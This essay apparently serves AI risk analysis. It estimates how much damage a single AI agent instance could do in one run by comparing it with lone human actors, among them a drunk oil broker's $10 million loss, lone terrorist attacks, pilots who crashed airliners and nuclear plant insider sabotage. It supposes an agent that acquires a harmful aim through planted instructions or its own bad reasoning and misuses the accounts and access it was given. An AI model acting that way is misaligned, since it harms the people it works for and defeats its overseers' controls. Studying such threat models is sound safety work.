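# How much damage one person has done alone, as a guide to what one AI agent could do

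## What is being estimated, and what counts as one agent and one window

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running programs, sending messages, moving files and using whatever accounts its operator has given it access to. Agents commonly work in separate runs, in which somebody gives a copy of the model a task and the copy stops when the task ends or somebody stops it. People who study the risks of such systems want to know how much harm one copy could do in one run. Such agents have existed for only a few years, so there is little direct evidence about the worst outcomes. There is a much longer record of the damage individual people have done alone, sometimes within hours, with an aircraft, a password or a trading account, and it is one possible source for an estimate.

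The reasoning from people to AI has three premises:

1. An AI instance may hold a harmful aim only for the length of its own run.
2. An instance whose aim ends with its run can do only as much harm as one agent can do in one run.
3. People who acted alone in the past show roughly how much that is.

If all three hold, the damage that lone people have done gives a rough estimate of the damage one AI instance could do. An AI instance is one copy of an AI model working on a task, from the start of its run to the end. Two copies of the same model working on two tasks are two instances.

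The premise about short-lived aims comes from how these systems work. All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that largely determine how the model behaves. A harmful tendency in the weights would be present in every copy, and many copies might then pursue the same end over many runs. But a copy's behavior also depends a good deal on its context, meaning the instructions, files and web pages it has taken in and its own reasoning so far. A copy can misread an order, follow an instruction that a stranger planted in a document, or reason its way to a bad plan, and these failures won't necessarily carry over to the next copy. The inference covers only failures of this kind.

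A short aim implies limited harm only if nothing makes new decisions towards the same aim after the run ends. A later copy might do so if it read the first one's notes and acted on them. Damage that appears later still counts towards the run that caused it. If an instance deletes a backup and nobody notices for a month, the loss is part of that instance's run.

Most of the dispute is about whether people are a fair guide, since an instance may be faster or more skilled than anyone in the record, or may start more copies of itself. A later section weighs those objections.

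### Typical value, existence proof, upper limit

Even if lone humans are a fair guide, one might want to learn three different things from their record, and each needs different evidence.

One quantity to estimate is the typical harm to expect when a lone agent turns to something destructive. This requires a good reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate a new one), which is hard to build. It has to include failed attacks and frauds that netted very little. Cases become famous because they were large, so a list drawn from headlines will overstate the typical case, perhaps by a lot. A database of completed attacks also leaves out people who gave up or were arrested first.

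Another is an existence proof, which shows that one agent can cause a given harm. One well-documented case is enough, however rare it is and however people learned of it. The proof applies to an AI instance only if the instance has comparable access and skill, and the weakness that the person used still exists. For example, a killing that required hands is not evidence that a program without them could do the same.

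For arguments about AI risk, the most important use of the record would be to set an upper limit on the damage one agent can do, but the record can't establish one. The largest case so far shows only that the limit is at least that high. Adding thousands of smaller cases may make a larger one look less likely, but it can't make a larger one impossible. How much less likely depends on whether the outcomes have a heavy tail, a pattern in which most events are small but very large ones are far more common than a bell curve would predict. "No single person has ever done that" is therefore weak support for "no single AI instance could". An upper limit has to come from the mechanism, such as how much money an account can commit, how many machines a password gives access to, or how soon somebody notices.

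### How alone is alone

A lone actor is someone who plans and carries out a harmful act without accomplices or orders, though others may have inspired them or helped unwittingly. An insider is someone who does harm using access that an organisation gave them, including access it failed to withdraw, such as a dismissed engineer's still-working password. Many people are both. Insiders matter particularly here because an AI instance that a company deploys starts out like an insider, with accounts and permissions it did not have to steal.

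The "without accomplices" part of the definition is not clear-cut. Threat assessment and targeted violence researchers Randy Borum, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil proposed describing lone offenders along three dimensions instead of sorting them into "lone" and "not lone". *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025), from the US not-for-profit research organisation CNA, defines loneness as the degree to which the offender started, planned and prepared the attack independently. Direction is the degree to which others personally instructed or guided the offender, and motivation is the degree to which an ideological grievance drove the act.

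CNA's *The Role of Extremist Communities in Radicalization* (2026) warns that lone actors who have no co-conspirators in the attack may still draw guidance and influence from extremist communities. So some of what looks like one person's work rests on other people's ideas and encouragement. CNA (2025) also notes, in a summary of the research, that a lone individual leaves a smaller footprint than a group and is harder to catch.

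Loneness and direction matter most for estimating what one agent can do. If others chose the target and worked out the plan, the damage is weaker evidence of what one person can do. Likewise, when a human picks the victim and corrects an AI agent at every step, the result is evidence of what a person can do with a powerful tool, and only partly evidence of what an instance would do by itself. Motivation matters less for the size of the harm, since a person can do expensive damage without any cause or grievance, as the case below illustrates.

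### What to record about each case

Seven things make the cases comparable:

- Access at the start: what the person could already reach or use, and who had granted it.
- Preparation window: the time from first deciding on or planning an act to the start of the act.
- Execution window: the time from the start of the harmful act to its end or interruption.
- Helpers, including people who had no idea they were helping.
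- Amplifier: something already in the world that turns a small action into large damage, such as an aircraft, borrowed money, self-spreading code or administrator rights.
- Direct damage: harm that the act itself caused, as opposed to harm from others' reactions to it.
- What stopped it.

The planning and action windows have to be kept separate because "one run" of an AI instance contains both. An attacker who spends a year preparing for a ten-minute attack may be a fair example of what an agent can do in a year, but not of what it can do in ten minutes. An instance that acquires a harmful aim halfway through its run has only the remaining half for both planning and action.

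Separating direct damage from reactions takes more judgement. A government that closes its airports after an attack may lose far more than the attacker destroyed. That loss is real, but its size depends on the government as well as the attacker.

Damage includes at least three kinds of loss, namely deaths, money, and data or service. Combining them into a single score would do more harm than good, because they have no agreed rate of exchange. A score would need a price for a life and a price for a day without a hospital's records, and the choice of prices would largely determine which cases ranked worst. Some losses are also harder to measure than others. Deaths can usually be counted within weeks, but estimates of the cost of a computer outage may depend mostly on assumptions about what the users would otherwise have done. A trading loss, unlike a death, is in large part a transfer, since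 the people on the other side of the trades gain what the firm loses.

### A worked case: the oil broker of June 2009

Steven Perkins worked in London for PVM Oil Futures, a brokerage that placed clients' orders for Brent crude futures. These are contracts to buy or sell North Sea oil at a later date, in lots of 1,000 barrels. His job was only to execute clients' orders, and PVM did no trading on its own account, according to a statement by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines And Bans Oil Futures Broker* (2010). But he could reach the exchange from home through an internet trading platform on his laptop, The Irish Times reported in *Trader banned after heavy drinking led to spike in crude prices* (2010).

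Perkins did hardly any preparation. He had been drinking through a company golf weekend and went on drinking on Monday 29 June. PLANADVISER's *Broker Fined for Manipulating Oil Prices*, which relays a Reuters account of the regulator's findings, reports that he first telephoned eight orders to PVM's own trading desk in the name of a client who had placed only one. In the early hours of Tuesday he bought from his laptop, building a position of 7,125,000 barrels in just over two hours. He later told the regulator that he had been in an alcoholic blackout. The execution window is a little over two hours if it begins with the overnight buying, or most of a day if it begins with Monday's telephone orders. The shorter figure seems more useful, because the overnight buying did most of the damage. His only helpers were the colleagues who took the telephone orders, and they apparently believed the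 orders came from a client.

The market amplified what one person could do, because one person with a login could commit his firm to enormous purchases at an hour when hardly anyone else was trading. Varma's *Drunken trading and risk limits* counts over 2,000 purchases worth about $520 million. According to exchange figures in FOW's *What shall we do with a drunken trader, early in the morning?*, 11,744 contracts changed hands across the whole market between 1am and 4am, compared with perhaps 600 on a normal night. The price rose from $71.30 to $73.50 a barrel over the same hours.

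The regulator's statement supports the headline volume but contains no figure for the loss. The FSA gives a position "in excess of 7,000 lots", or over 7 million barrels. The loss figure comes from the firm. *Oil broker PVM hit by trading loss* reports PVM's announcement that it had lost just under $10 million, and Varma, drawing on the Telegraph, gives $9.8 million. The figures are consistent with one another. Dividing $520 million by 7.125 million barrels gives an average purchase price of about $73, which is within the night's range, and a loss of $9.8 million then means that PVM sold for about $1.40 a barrel less than Perkins had paid. The loss was under 2% of the sum he had put at risk, but it was severe for a small firm. PVM reported a loss of $7.6 million for the year, from which Varma infers that the one night cost it more than four times its normal annual profit, though he is working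 from a single year's result.

The effect on the oil price is harder to count as direct damage. The FSA held that the price rose significantly as a direct result of the trades, and NBR's *If you drink and trade oil futures, you’re a bloody idiot* (2010) puts the rise at about $1.65 a barrel. Some traders disagreed at the time. In *Rogue PVM oil deals not behind price spike say traders*, a commodities specialist at the Russian bank VTB argued that the market had already been climbing and that much larger forces were at work. Trading was thin at that hour, so the FSA's view seems more plausible for the overnight jump itself. But some of the rise may have come from other traders reacting to it, and none of these accounts estimates what it cost anyone else. The entry for direct damage is therefore PVM's loss of almost $10 million, with no deaths and no lost data or service.

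Nobody stopped the buying, which was over before the office opened. Clerks and compliance staff found the trades when they came in on Tuesday morning. Perkins claimed that the client had been with him through the night. PVM then blocked him from trading and, as Expatica's *London broker banned after drunken trades hiked oil price* reports, sold the rest of the oil. The FSA fined him £72,000 and banned him from the industry for at least five years, but it did not criticize the firm. Varma finds that hard to accept, and he has a point. A half-billion-dollar overnight purchase, supposedly for a small independent trader, ought to have triggered some automatic control.

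The case shows that an insider with ordinary access and no real plan can lose his employer almost $10 million in about two hours. Perkins did everything by keyboard or telephone, so an AI instance with the same account could have done it too. The case doesn't set an upper limit on the damage, even for that account on that night. Brent closed at $69.23 on Tuesday afternoon. If PVM had still held the whole position then, it would have lost about $27 million at that price, even though Perkins would have done nothing different. PVM's own selling may have helped push the price down that far.

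## Attacks by individuals: deaths, preparation and failure

Steven Perkins cost his employer almost $10 million in one night but physically hurt no one. People who set out alone to injure or kill are much better documented, because terrorism researchers have collected such cases for years. Most of the attacks they have collected killed no one.

### The typical attack

*Lone-Actor Terrorism*, by Mahmut Cengiz and Kutluer Karademir in HSToday, describes their dataset of 923 attacks in 64 countries between 2010 and 2024. Two coders independently reviewed media reports and counted an attack only if the attacker had no orders from, or formal ties to, a terrorist organisation and there was evidence of a terrorist ideology, such as writings or social media posts. About half of the attacks took place in Israel and Palestine, 21% in Europe and 18% in North America.

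Just under 28% of the attacks killed someone, and about 53% injured someone. The mean was 1.02 deaths and 4.40 injuries per attack, or about 3.7 deaths per fatal attack. A typical fatal attack probably killed fewer, because a few very deadly ones raise the average. The mean implies about 940 deaths in all. The 2016 lorry attack in Nice killed 86 people and the 2011 attacks in Norway killed 77, and both seem to meet the criteria. If the dataset includes both, two men caused about one in six of the deaths.

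The choice of targets, by contrast, lowers the average. Security forces were the target in 40% of the attacks, but only 111 of their members died, or about 0.3 per attack. Attacks on civilians, a third of the total, averaged about 1.9 deaths. Soldiers and police can shoot back, so a dataset with fewer attacks on them would probably show a higher mean.

Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, found a similar pattern in Europe. They identified 98 plots in thirty countries between 2000 and 2014, of which 72 reached the point of attack. Of the 98 plots, 76% killed nobody and 58% injured nobody. The mean was 1.99 deaths per plot, but Anders Breivik's attacks in Norway caused 77 of the 195 deaths. Without him the mean falls to 1.22. They also counted 19 plots by two or three people as "lone" plots.

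Weapons account for much of the variation. In the HSToday data, attackers used knives and other hand-held weapons most often, and many of those attacks caused only minor injuries or none. Rifles, explosives and vehicles were rarer and deadlier. In Europe, Ellis and colleagues found an average of 6.65 deaths per attack for firearms, 0.57 for explosives and 0.36 for blades. Fewer than half of the explosives plots became attacks, whereas every plot they identified as a firearms plot did. People acting alone seem to be much more effective with a weapon that already works than with one they have to build.

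Neither dataset shows what usually happens when one person decides to attack. The HSToday data contain no plots that the police stopped. Ellis and colleagues tried to include such plots, but many never become public. The typical outcome is therefore probably milder than either mean suggests. But both datasets leave out killers without a political or ideological motive, some of whom have killed as many people as any terrorist acting alone, as the deadliest cases below show.

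Lone attacks can look much deadlier in smaller samples. The FBI's study of lone terrorists in the United States covers 52 attackers between 1972 and 2015. According to HSToday, 33 of their attacks (63%) were fatal. Those attacks killed 258 people, a mean of 7.8 each, which is about twice the figure from the larger dataset. American access to guns may explain part of the gap. Selection may explain the rest, since a study of 52 cases over more than forty years is likely to contain the serious ones.

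### Lone attackers compared with groups

If groups reliably did far more damage than individuals, acting alone would itself limit the harm. Researchers disagree about whether they do, largely because they have studied different attacks.

Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, compared attacks in fifteen developed countries between 1970 and 2010. He found that attacks by organisations were generally far more lethal than attacks by individuals, except in the United States, where lone attackers were usually deadlier. In his summary for Good Authority (2016), he wrote that group attacks in these countries killed almost one person on average, and that the typical lone attack killed about half as many. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, cite earlier research that found a similar gap, with 0.62 deaths per lone attack and about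 1.60 per group attack.

Phillips thinks the United States is different because its counterterrorism agencies are unusually good at disrupting organisations, whose members have to communicate. This would explain why groups do badly there, but not why American lone attackers also kill more people than lone attackers elsewhere. Good Authority suggests that the reason could be imitation of earlier shootings, other cultural factors or easier access to high-capacity weapons. Given the European figures for firearms, access to guns seems the most plausible explanation. Phillips also took the group attacks from a database and the lone attacks from another researcher's book, so part of the difference may come from how cases were selected for each.

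CNA notes that in 2022 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged lone actors to be the most lethal domestic extremist threat, a view that fits his exception. The agencies could be right even if most lone attacks kill nobody, because they were comparing lone actors with other domestic extremists.

Turner, Chermak and Freilich, in *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, studied 230 attacks in the United States. They included only attacks in which somebody died, because many terrorists don't intend to kill. They estimated that attacks by formal or informal groups caused about 0.6 times as many deaths as attacks by lone actors, and that attacks by people who acted together without belonging to a clear group caused about 0.4 times as many. With injuries included, the ratios fell to about 0.3 and 0.2. They regard most of the differences in deaths as marginal and the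 differences in total casualties as significant.

The researchers adjusted these ratios for the weapon, the number of attackers and several other factors. The ratios therefore don't directly show whether a group would do more damage in practice, since one reason to join a group is to get better weapons and more attackers. The sample also leaves out everyone who tried to kill and failed, so it can be used to compare how bad fatal attacks were, but not how likely an attacker was to kill anyone.

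The best comparison of success rates comes from *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024), which used professional risk assessments of 143 people convicted of extremist offences. *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (Jacques, 2024) reports that 30% of the 44 lone actors completed their plans, compared with 40% of the 20 people who worked in pairs and 41% of the 79 who worked in groups. The police and security services stopped most plots in all three categories.

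The gap in completion rates is weak evidence that lone attackers are less capable. Thirty per cent of 44 is only about 13 people, so a difference of eleven percentage points could easily be due to chance. Members of one group may also share a single plot, so one successful plot can count several times.

A bigger problem is that a sample of convicted people would exclude attackers who died during their attacks. In the worldwide HSToday data, about 37% of attacks ended with the attacker's death, and attackers were more likely to be killed in the more severe attacks. The sample would therefore understate how often lone attackers succeed and leave out many of the worst cases.

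By contrast, the European data probably overstate how often plots succeed. Ellis and colleagues found 79 plots by single individuals, of which 60 (76%) became attacks. Launching an attack is easier than completing a plan, and public reports miss many plots that never became attacks. Schuurman and colleagues cite evidence that lone actors complete fewer attacks than groups, while Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?*, cite evidence that they complete more, because simple plots are harder to detect. None of these percentages should be treated as the general success rate.

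The attacker's weapon seems to matter more for the average death toll than whether the attacker acts alone. Average deaths in lone and group attacks differ by a factor of about two or three, and group attacks don't always have the higher average. In Europe, the averages for firearms and knife attacks differed by a factor of 18.

No outsider acting alone has come close to killing as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 and needed nineteen hijackers with an organisation behind them. Turner and colleagues reran their analysis without those attacks and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, so that two extreme cases would not decide the result. This is sensible for judging which kind of attacker is usually worse, but the extreme cases matter most for a worst-case estimate. A later section considers what the spread of past outcomes implies about larger ones.

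### How long attackers prepare

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) used police files on 63 American shooters from 2000 to 2013 to measure two periods, planning and preparing. Planning starts with the decision to use violence and includes choosing a target, so it corresponds to the preparation window defined earlier. Preparing covers only getting the means, such as a gun or ammunition.

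In 26 of the 34 cases where researchers could establish the planning time (about three-quarters), the shooter planned for a week or longer. Preparing took less time. Of the shooters whose preparation time was known, 46% spent a week or longer on it. Four shooters planned and prepared in less than 24 hours. Most shooters attacked a place they already knew, often a school or workplace, which presumably saved them time. These figures probably overstate how long a typical shooter takes, because the researchers excluded shootings that looked like spontaneous reactions, such as fights that escalated.

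Terrorists who act alone seem to take longer. Schuurman and colleagues studied 55 of them in Europe and North America and found that the various parts of planning and preparation generally began months or even years before the attack or arrest. Only 11% decided on violence spontaneously. But the researchers chose most of their cases because detailed information about the preparation existed, and longer preparation leaves more evidence. They also treat their timings as suggestive because many dates were approximate.

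Other estimates of preparation time are shorter. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, reports that terrorists generally began preparing less than six months before the attack, though its figure covers groups as well as individuals. An FBI official gave a similar estimate for successful attackers, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Official*. Preparation therefore seems to usually take weeks to months, with a minority of cases shorter or longer.

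A six-month preparation window is calendar time, which may be far longer than the time an attack's preparatory tasks took. *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2014) examined 264 completed or prevented incidents and found 2.49 recorded preparatory acts per incident for lone actors and 8.42 for groups, though both spent about as long planning. Many acts leave no record, so the true numbers are higher, but two or three purchases or journeys probably didn't fill half a year. Much of the time probably went on ordinary life, hesitation and waiting.

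The same study found that lone actors went more than 1,900 days on average between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. Schuurman and Carthy point out that the research behind this finding covers only 17 lone actors. Lone actors were responsible for 65 of the incidents, so each was involved in almost four on average, and a few people with long careers could account for most of the 1,900-day average. The average is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the police find somebody who is preparing a single attack.

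Most lone attackers are careless while they prepare. Of the 55 that Schuurman and colleagues studied, 86% told other people about their extremist views, and 58% gave somebody reason to think they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent. Only 26% took measures to keep the plot secret. Almost half came into contact with the authorities during planning or preparation, although often for unrelated reasons. HSToday reports that in a quarter of the FBI's lone terrorism cases, at least one other person knew about the planning or preparation. Long preparation gives other people time to notice and intervene. But the few attackers who do take precautions, including Breivik, are among the most dangerous.

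Many of these attackers also had help. Schuurman and colleagues found that 29% had help with preparation and 16% with planning, ranging from advice on targets to guidance on weapons. Somebody else pressed or directed the attacker to act in only two cases. So attackers usually decided to act on their own, but other people's knowledge sometimes contributed to the damage.

### The deadliest attacks

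Four attacks illustrate how much harm one outsider has done. None of the attackers had privileged access to the place he attacked.

| Attack | Deaths | Preparation window | Execution window | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Land social club fire, New York, 1990 | 87 | Under an hour | Minutes | Nobody stopped the arsonist, who walked away; police arrested him later |
| Lorry attack, Nice, 2016 | 86 | Probably months, with the lorry hired days before | Under five minutes | Police shot the driver |
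| Bombing and shooting, Norway, 2011 | 77 | More than a year | About three hours | The gunman surrendered to armed police |
| Concert shooting, Las Vegas, 2017 | 60 | About a year of buying guns | About ten minutes | The gunman stopped firing and killed himself |

In each case the harmful act took minutes or hours. Three of the four attacks followed long preparation, but the deadliest, the Happy Land club fire, did not. The man who set it had quarrelled at the club with his former girlfriend, left, and come back to start the fire. He had no real plan, yet he killed more people than Breivik, who had prepared for more than a year. The building made the fire deadlier. The city had ordered the club to close more than a year earlier because it lacked proper fire exits and sprinklers, but it was still open and crowded that night.

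In 2003 a man set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died, more than at Happy Land. Many of the Daegu victims were on a second train that pulled in alongside, which the arsonist could hardly have counted on. As with the oil broker, the damage depended heavily on what other people did after the arsonist acted.

A faster police response might have saved many lives in Norway but could have made much less difference in Nice or Las Vegas. The bomb in Oslo killed eight people, and the shooting on the island of Utøya killed 69 more. The shooting lasted more than an hour because armed police took that long to reach the gunman. The Las Vegas gunman killed 60 people and wounded hundreds more in about ten minutes by firing rapid-fire weapons into a dense crowd, and he stopped well before police entered his room.

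The Nice attack is a doubtful example of an attack by one person acting alone. The driver was alone in the lorry, but in 2022 a French court convicted eight people in connection with the attack, including two for belonging to a terrorist conspiracy with him. The attack shows what one person can do in five minutes with a heavy vehicle, but it is weaker evidence of what one person can plan and prepare without help.

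Most terrorism datasets would leave out Happy Land and Las Vegas for a different reason. The Happy Land arsonist had a personal grievance, and the FBI found no single clear motive for the Las Vegas shooting. A researcher who looked only at ideological attacks would miss both, including Happy Land, the clearest case of a very high death toll with hardly any preparation. Excluding them makes little sense when the question is how much harm one agent can do.

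All of these attacks needed a person physically at the scene, so they show that a person can do this much damage, but not that an AI agent could. Each attacker did, however, increase the harm he could do by using something already there, whether a vehicle, a crowded building or a dense crowd within range of guns he could buy. Insiders, covered in the next section, sometimes start with the means to do much more harm. Airline pilots have killed more people in a single act than any of the four attackers in the table.

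### Chemical, biological and radiological weapons

Many attacks by individuals using unconventional weapons have so far failed or been small, though some people worry that one person could do far more harm with such a weapon than with a gun or a lorry. Terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials is extremely rare, whoever attempts it, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), and about three quarters of the known cases involve chemicals.

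In *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, Lauren Pinson and her colleagues at START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland, analysed 458 such events between 1990 and 2011. Individuals and small cells without links to a larger group made up 14% of the perpetrators. That is roughly 64 events, or about three a year worldwide. Of these, 51% led to an actual attack, compared with 42% of the events involving formal organisations.

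The higher rate doesn't mean that lone actors were more capable, because a person who attempts something easy is more likely to reach the point of attack. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, found that lone actors' plots and attacks were cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of organisations, and that lone actors largely matched their ambitions to their abilities. Pinson concluded that the individuals and small cells "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". They were the only perpetrators of radiological attacks in the data, but none of them used a nuclear weapon or nuclear material.

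An "attack" in these figures need not have killed anyone. The European data suggest that unconventional weapons caused few deaths there. Ellis and colleagues attribute 89% of the deaths in their database to firearms, 4% to explosives and 2% to blades. All other methods account for about 5%, or ten deaths in fifteen years, and unconventional weapons caused at most some of those.

The potential for disruption is larger. Ackerman and Pinson think lone actors pose a genuine threat of at least mass disruption. Unconventional attacks by lone actors also tend to attract better media coverage than those by organisations. Much of the cost of disruption would come from reactions to the attack, through evacuations, closures and public fear, rather than from direct damage, so a small release of a frightening substance could be very expensive even if it killed nobody.

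Most of the people who have tried these attacks had little expertise and no access to dangerous materials. The low death toll so far is much weaker evidence about someone who has both. In the best-known biological attack attributed to one person, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory.

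## Sabotage by insiders

If the Justice Department was right about who sent the anthrax letters, the sender did not have to break in anywhere to get a lethal organism, because he worked with it every day. Outsiders first have to obtain a weapon or get past a guard or a password, and many plots fail at that stage. Insiders skip that stage, so the damage they can do depends mainly on what their job controls, and much less on their effort or skill. Traders who lose their employers' money in unauthorised deals are also insiders, but a later section covers them.

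Access increases the damage an insider can do, and it also gives them knowledge of the defences. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, give the example of Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who spied for Russia. He could search the FBI's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

Insiders have done the most damage when the job itself supplied the means. Being on the inside isn't enough to make someone more destructive. Bunn and Sagan also describe the US Army major who shot dead 13 people and wounded 29 at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. His post put him among his victims but didn't give him a weapon more powerful than a gun, and gunmen with no special access have killed many more people.

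### Pilots who crashed their own aircraft

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and put the aircraft into a descent. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and this kept the captain from getting back in. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that Lubitz had briefly selected the same descent on the outbound flight that morning, apparently as a rehearsal, and had looked up cockpit doors in the days before, so he had prepared for at least a few days.

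On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir flight 990 went into a steep dive soon after it left New York for Cairo, while the relief first officer was alone at the controls. The captain got back to the cockpit within seconds and tried to pull out, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic about three minutes after the dive began, killing all 217 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but could not determine his reasons. The Egyptian authorities blamed a fault in the system that controls the aircraft's pitch. The American finding seems better supported, because the US investigators could not find a mechanical failure that matched the aircraft's recorded movements, and somebody shut off the engines during the dive.

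Investigators have attributed several other airline crashes to one of the pilots.

| Flight | Deaths | Official findings |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines 350, 1982 | 24 of 174 on board | Act of a mentally ill captain |
| Royal Air Maroc 630, 1994 | 44 | Deliberate act by the captain |
| SilkAir 185, 1997 | 104 | US investigators blamed a pilot; Indonesia's left the cause undetermined |
| EgyptAir 990, 1999 | 217 | US and Egyptian findings conflict |
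| LAM Mozambique 470, 2013 | 33 | Deliberate act by the captain |
| Germanwings 9525, 2015 | 150 | Deliberate act by the co-pilot |

These six crashes killed 572 people. The two since 2010 killed 183, about a fifth as many as all the lone terrorist attacks in the HSToday data killed. Lubitz killed 149 people besides himself, over 70% more than the arsonist at the Happy Land club. If the US finding on EgyptAir 990 is right, the plane's first officer killed more people than even the Daegu arsonist.

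The airline pilots killed so many people mainly because of the size and load of their aircraft, not because they were more determined or better prepared than other attackers. Most pilots who kill themselves by crashing do so in light aircraft with nobody else on board. Two crashes into buildings were much the same kind of act as the airline crashes, but involved small planes and killed far fewer people. In 2010 a man flew into an office building in Austin, Texas, that housed tax officials, killing himself and one other person. In 2002 a teenager flew into a tower in Tampa, Florida, and killed only himself.

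Three crashes with even larger or similar tolls are unproven:

- Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. Malaysia's official report of 2018 did not determine the cause. The investigators thought that somebody had turned the aircraft off its course by hand, but they couldn't say who, and they couldn't exclude interference by someone other than the pilots. Searchers have never recovered the flight recorders.
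- China Eastern flight 5735 dived into a hillside in March 2022 and killed 132 people. American officials told reporters that year that the flight data pointed to a deliberate act. The Chinese inquiry is still open, and the authorities have not published a final report.
- Air India flight 171 crashed seconds after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025. It killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground.

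The most recent official evidence comes from the Air India crash. According to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026), the preliminary report found that both fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position just after take-off, but it did not establish why. It said that one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other denied doing so, but it did not identify which pilot was which. *Indien* (August 2026), from the German aviation site aero.de, reported that India had moved some way from the theory that the switches had malfunctioned.

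That makes a human act more likely, but it doesn't show whether the act was deliberate or a mistake, and Indian pilots dispute that there was a human act at all. Chitra's *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* reports simulator tests by the Federation of Indian Pilots that suggest the switches were still in the "run" position when the engines began to fail. The federation's engineers suspect an electrical or system failure. The federation has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though that doesn't make the tests wrong. The investigators told India's Supreme Court in July 2026 that they expected a draft of the final report around October.

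The three unproven crashes killed 631 people, so counting them would more than double the death toll from deliberate crashes. It would have less effect on the estimate of what one pilot can do, raising the largest toll from a single crash from 217 to 260. Neither figure is an upper limit, because some airliners carry more than 500 people and an aircraft can also kill people on the ground. The two that hit the World Trade Center in 2001 killed about 2,750 people. The September 11 plot needed nineteen men largely because the hijackers had to seize the aircraft first, whereas an airline pilot already controls the aircraft.

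These crashes took very little physical effort and depended mainly on control of the aircraft, so software with the same control could presumably cause them too. But someone would have to give it that control, or it would have to find a way to take it.

### Nuclear plants and an anthrax laboratory

Insiders at nuclear plants have access to something potentially much more dangerous than an aircraft, but none has caused a mass disaster. In December 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who worked at the Koeberg nuclear power station in South Africa, planted explosives there and set them off before the plant had begun operating. Nobody was hurt, but the damage delayed its opening by many months. Bunn and Sagan note that Wilkinson acted with the African National Congress, the movement fighting apartheid, so he was not a lone actor.

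The suspected sabotage at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California was much smaller. In 2012, while the plant was not running, staff found engine coolant in the oil of a backup diesel generator. The coolant would have made the generator fail if the plant had needed it. The company's investigation found evidence of potential tampering, and Bunn and Sagan treat the case as apparent insider sabotage.

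In August 2014, somebody interfered with the lubrication of the steam turbine at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium. The turbine overheated and was severely damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically. It stayed out of service until December, and estimates of the total cost exceed €100 million. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and no radiation escaped. Investigators suspected an insider because few other people could have reached the equipment. No court has convicted anyone, so it is not certain that one person acted alone, and how long the preparation took is unknown.

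Less serious incidents were once fairly common. In a study cited by Bunn and Sagan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the only case in this group that killed anyone. They infected at least 22 people, five of whom died, and contaminated 35 postal facilities and seven buildings on Capitol Hill. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, and Bunn and Sagan accept that as the best reading of the evidence. They think he mainly wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, which would have helped his vaccine work.

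There are reasons to doubt that Ivins sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the case. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, who was innocent and received a settlement of several million dollars from the government. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to a flask Ivins was responsible for, but did not prove one. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder at work unnoticed. Ivins still seems the most likely sender, because the FBI's case also rested on his unexplained late nights in the laboratory and his behavior afterwards. But the letters are weaker evidence of what a lone insider can do than the Germanwings crash is.

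None of these cases became a disaster, which may be because the saboteurs did not want one, because safety systems prevented it, or because of luck. Limited intent explains Koeberg best. Bunn and Sagan write that the explosion there and the tampering at San Onofre both seem to have been messages to management, not attempts to spread radioactivity. An anti-apartheid bombing was an unlikely way to send management a message, but they seem right about the radioactivity, since Wilkinson attacked a plant that was not yet running. They also argue that Ivins did not intend to kill many people, and that the death toll would probably have been much larger if he had. The letters named the substance and recommended an antibiotic, which fits that view, but Ivins is dead and may not have sent them, so his motives remain a guess.

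At Doel, the safety systems worked as designed. San Onofre was protected partly by luck, or at least by redundancy, because the bad generator would have mattered only if the plant had lost outside power at the same time.

Nobody in these cases seems to have tried to cause a meltdown, so the cases don't show how well the safety systems would hold up against a skilled insider who was trying to cause one. Bunn and Sagan argue that several independent layers of protection can make an insider's task very difficult, but they also give reasons not to trust any one layer. Researchers who tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal got past all of them undetected, in about five minutes on average. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee and reached the wall of a building that held weapons-grade uranium.

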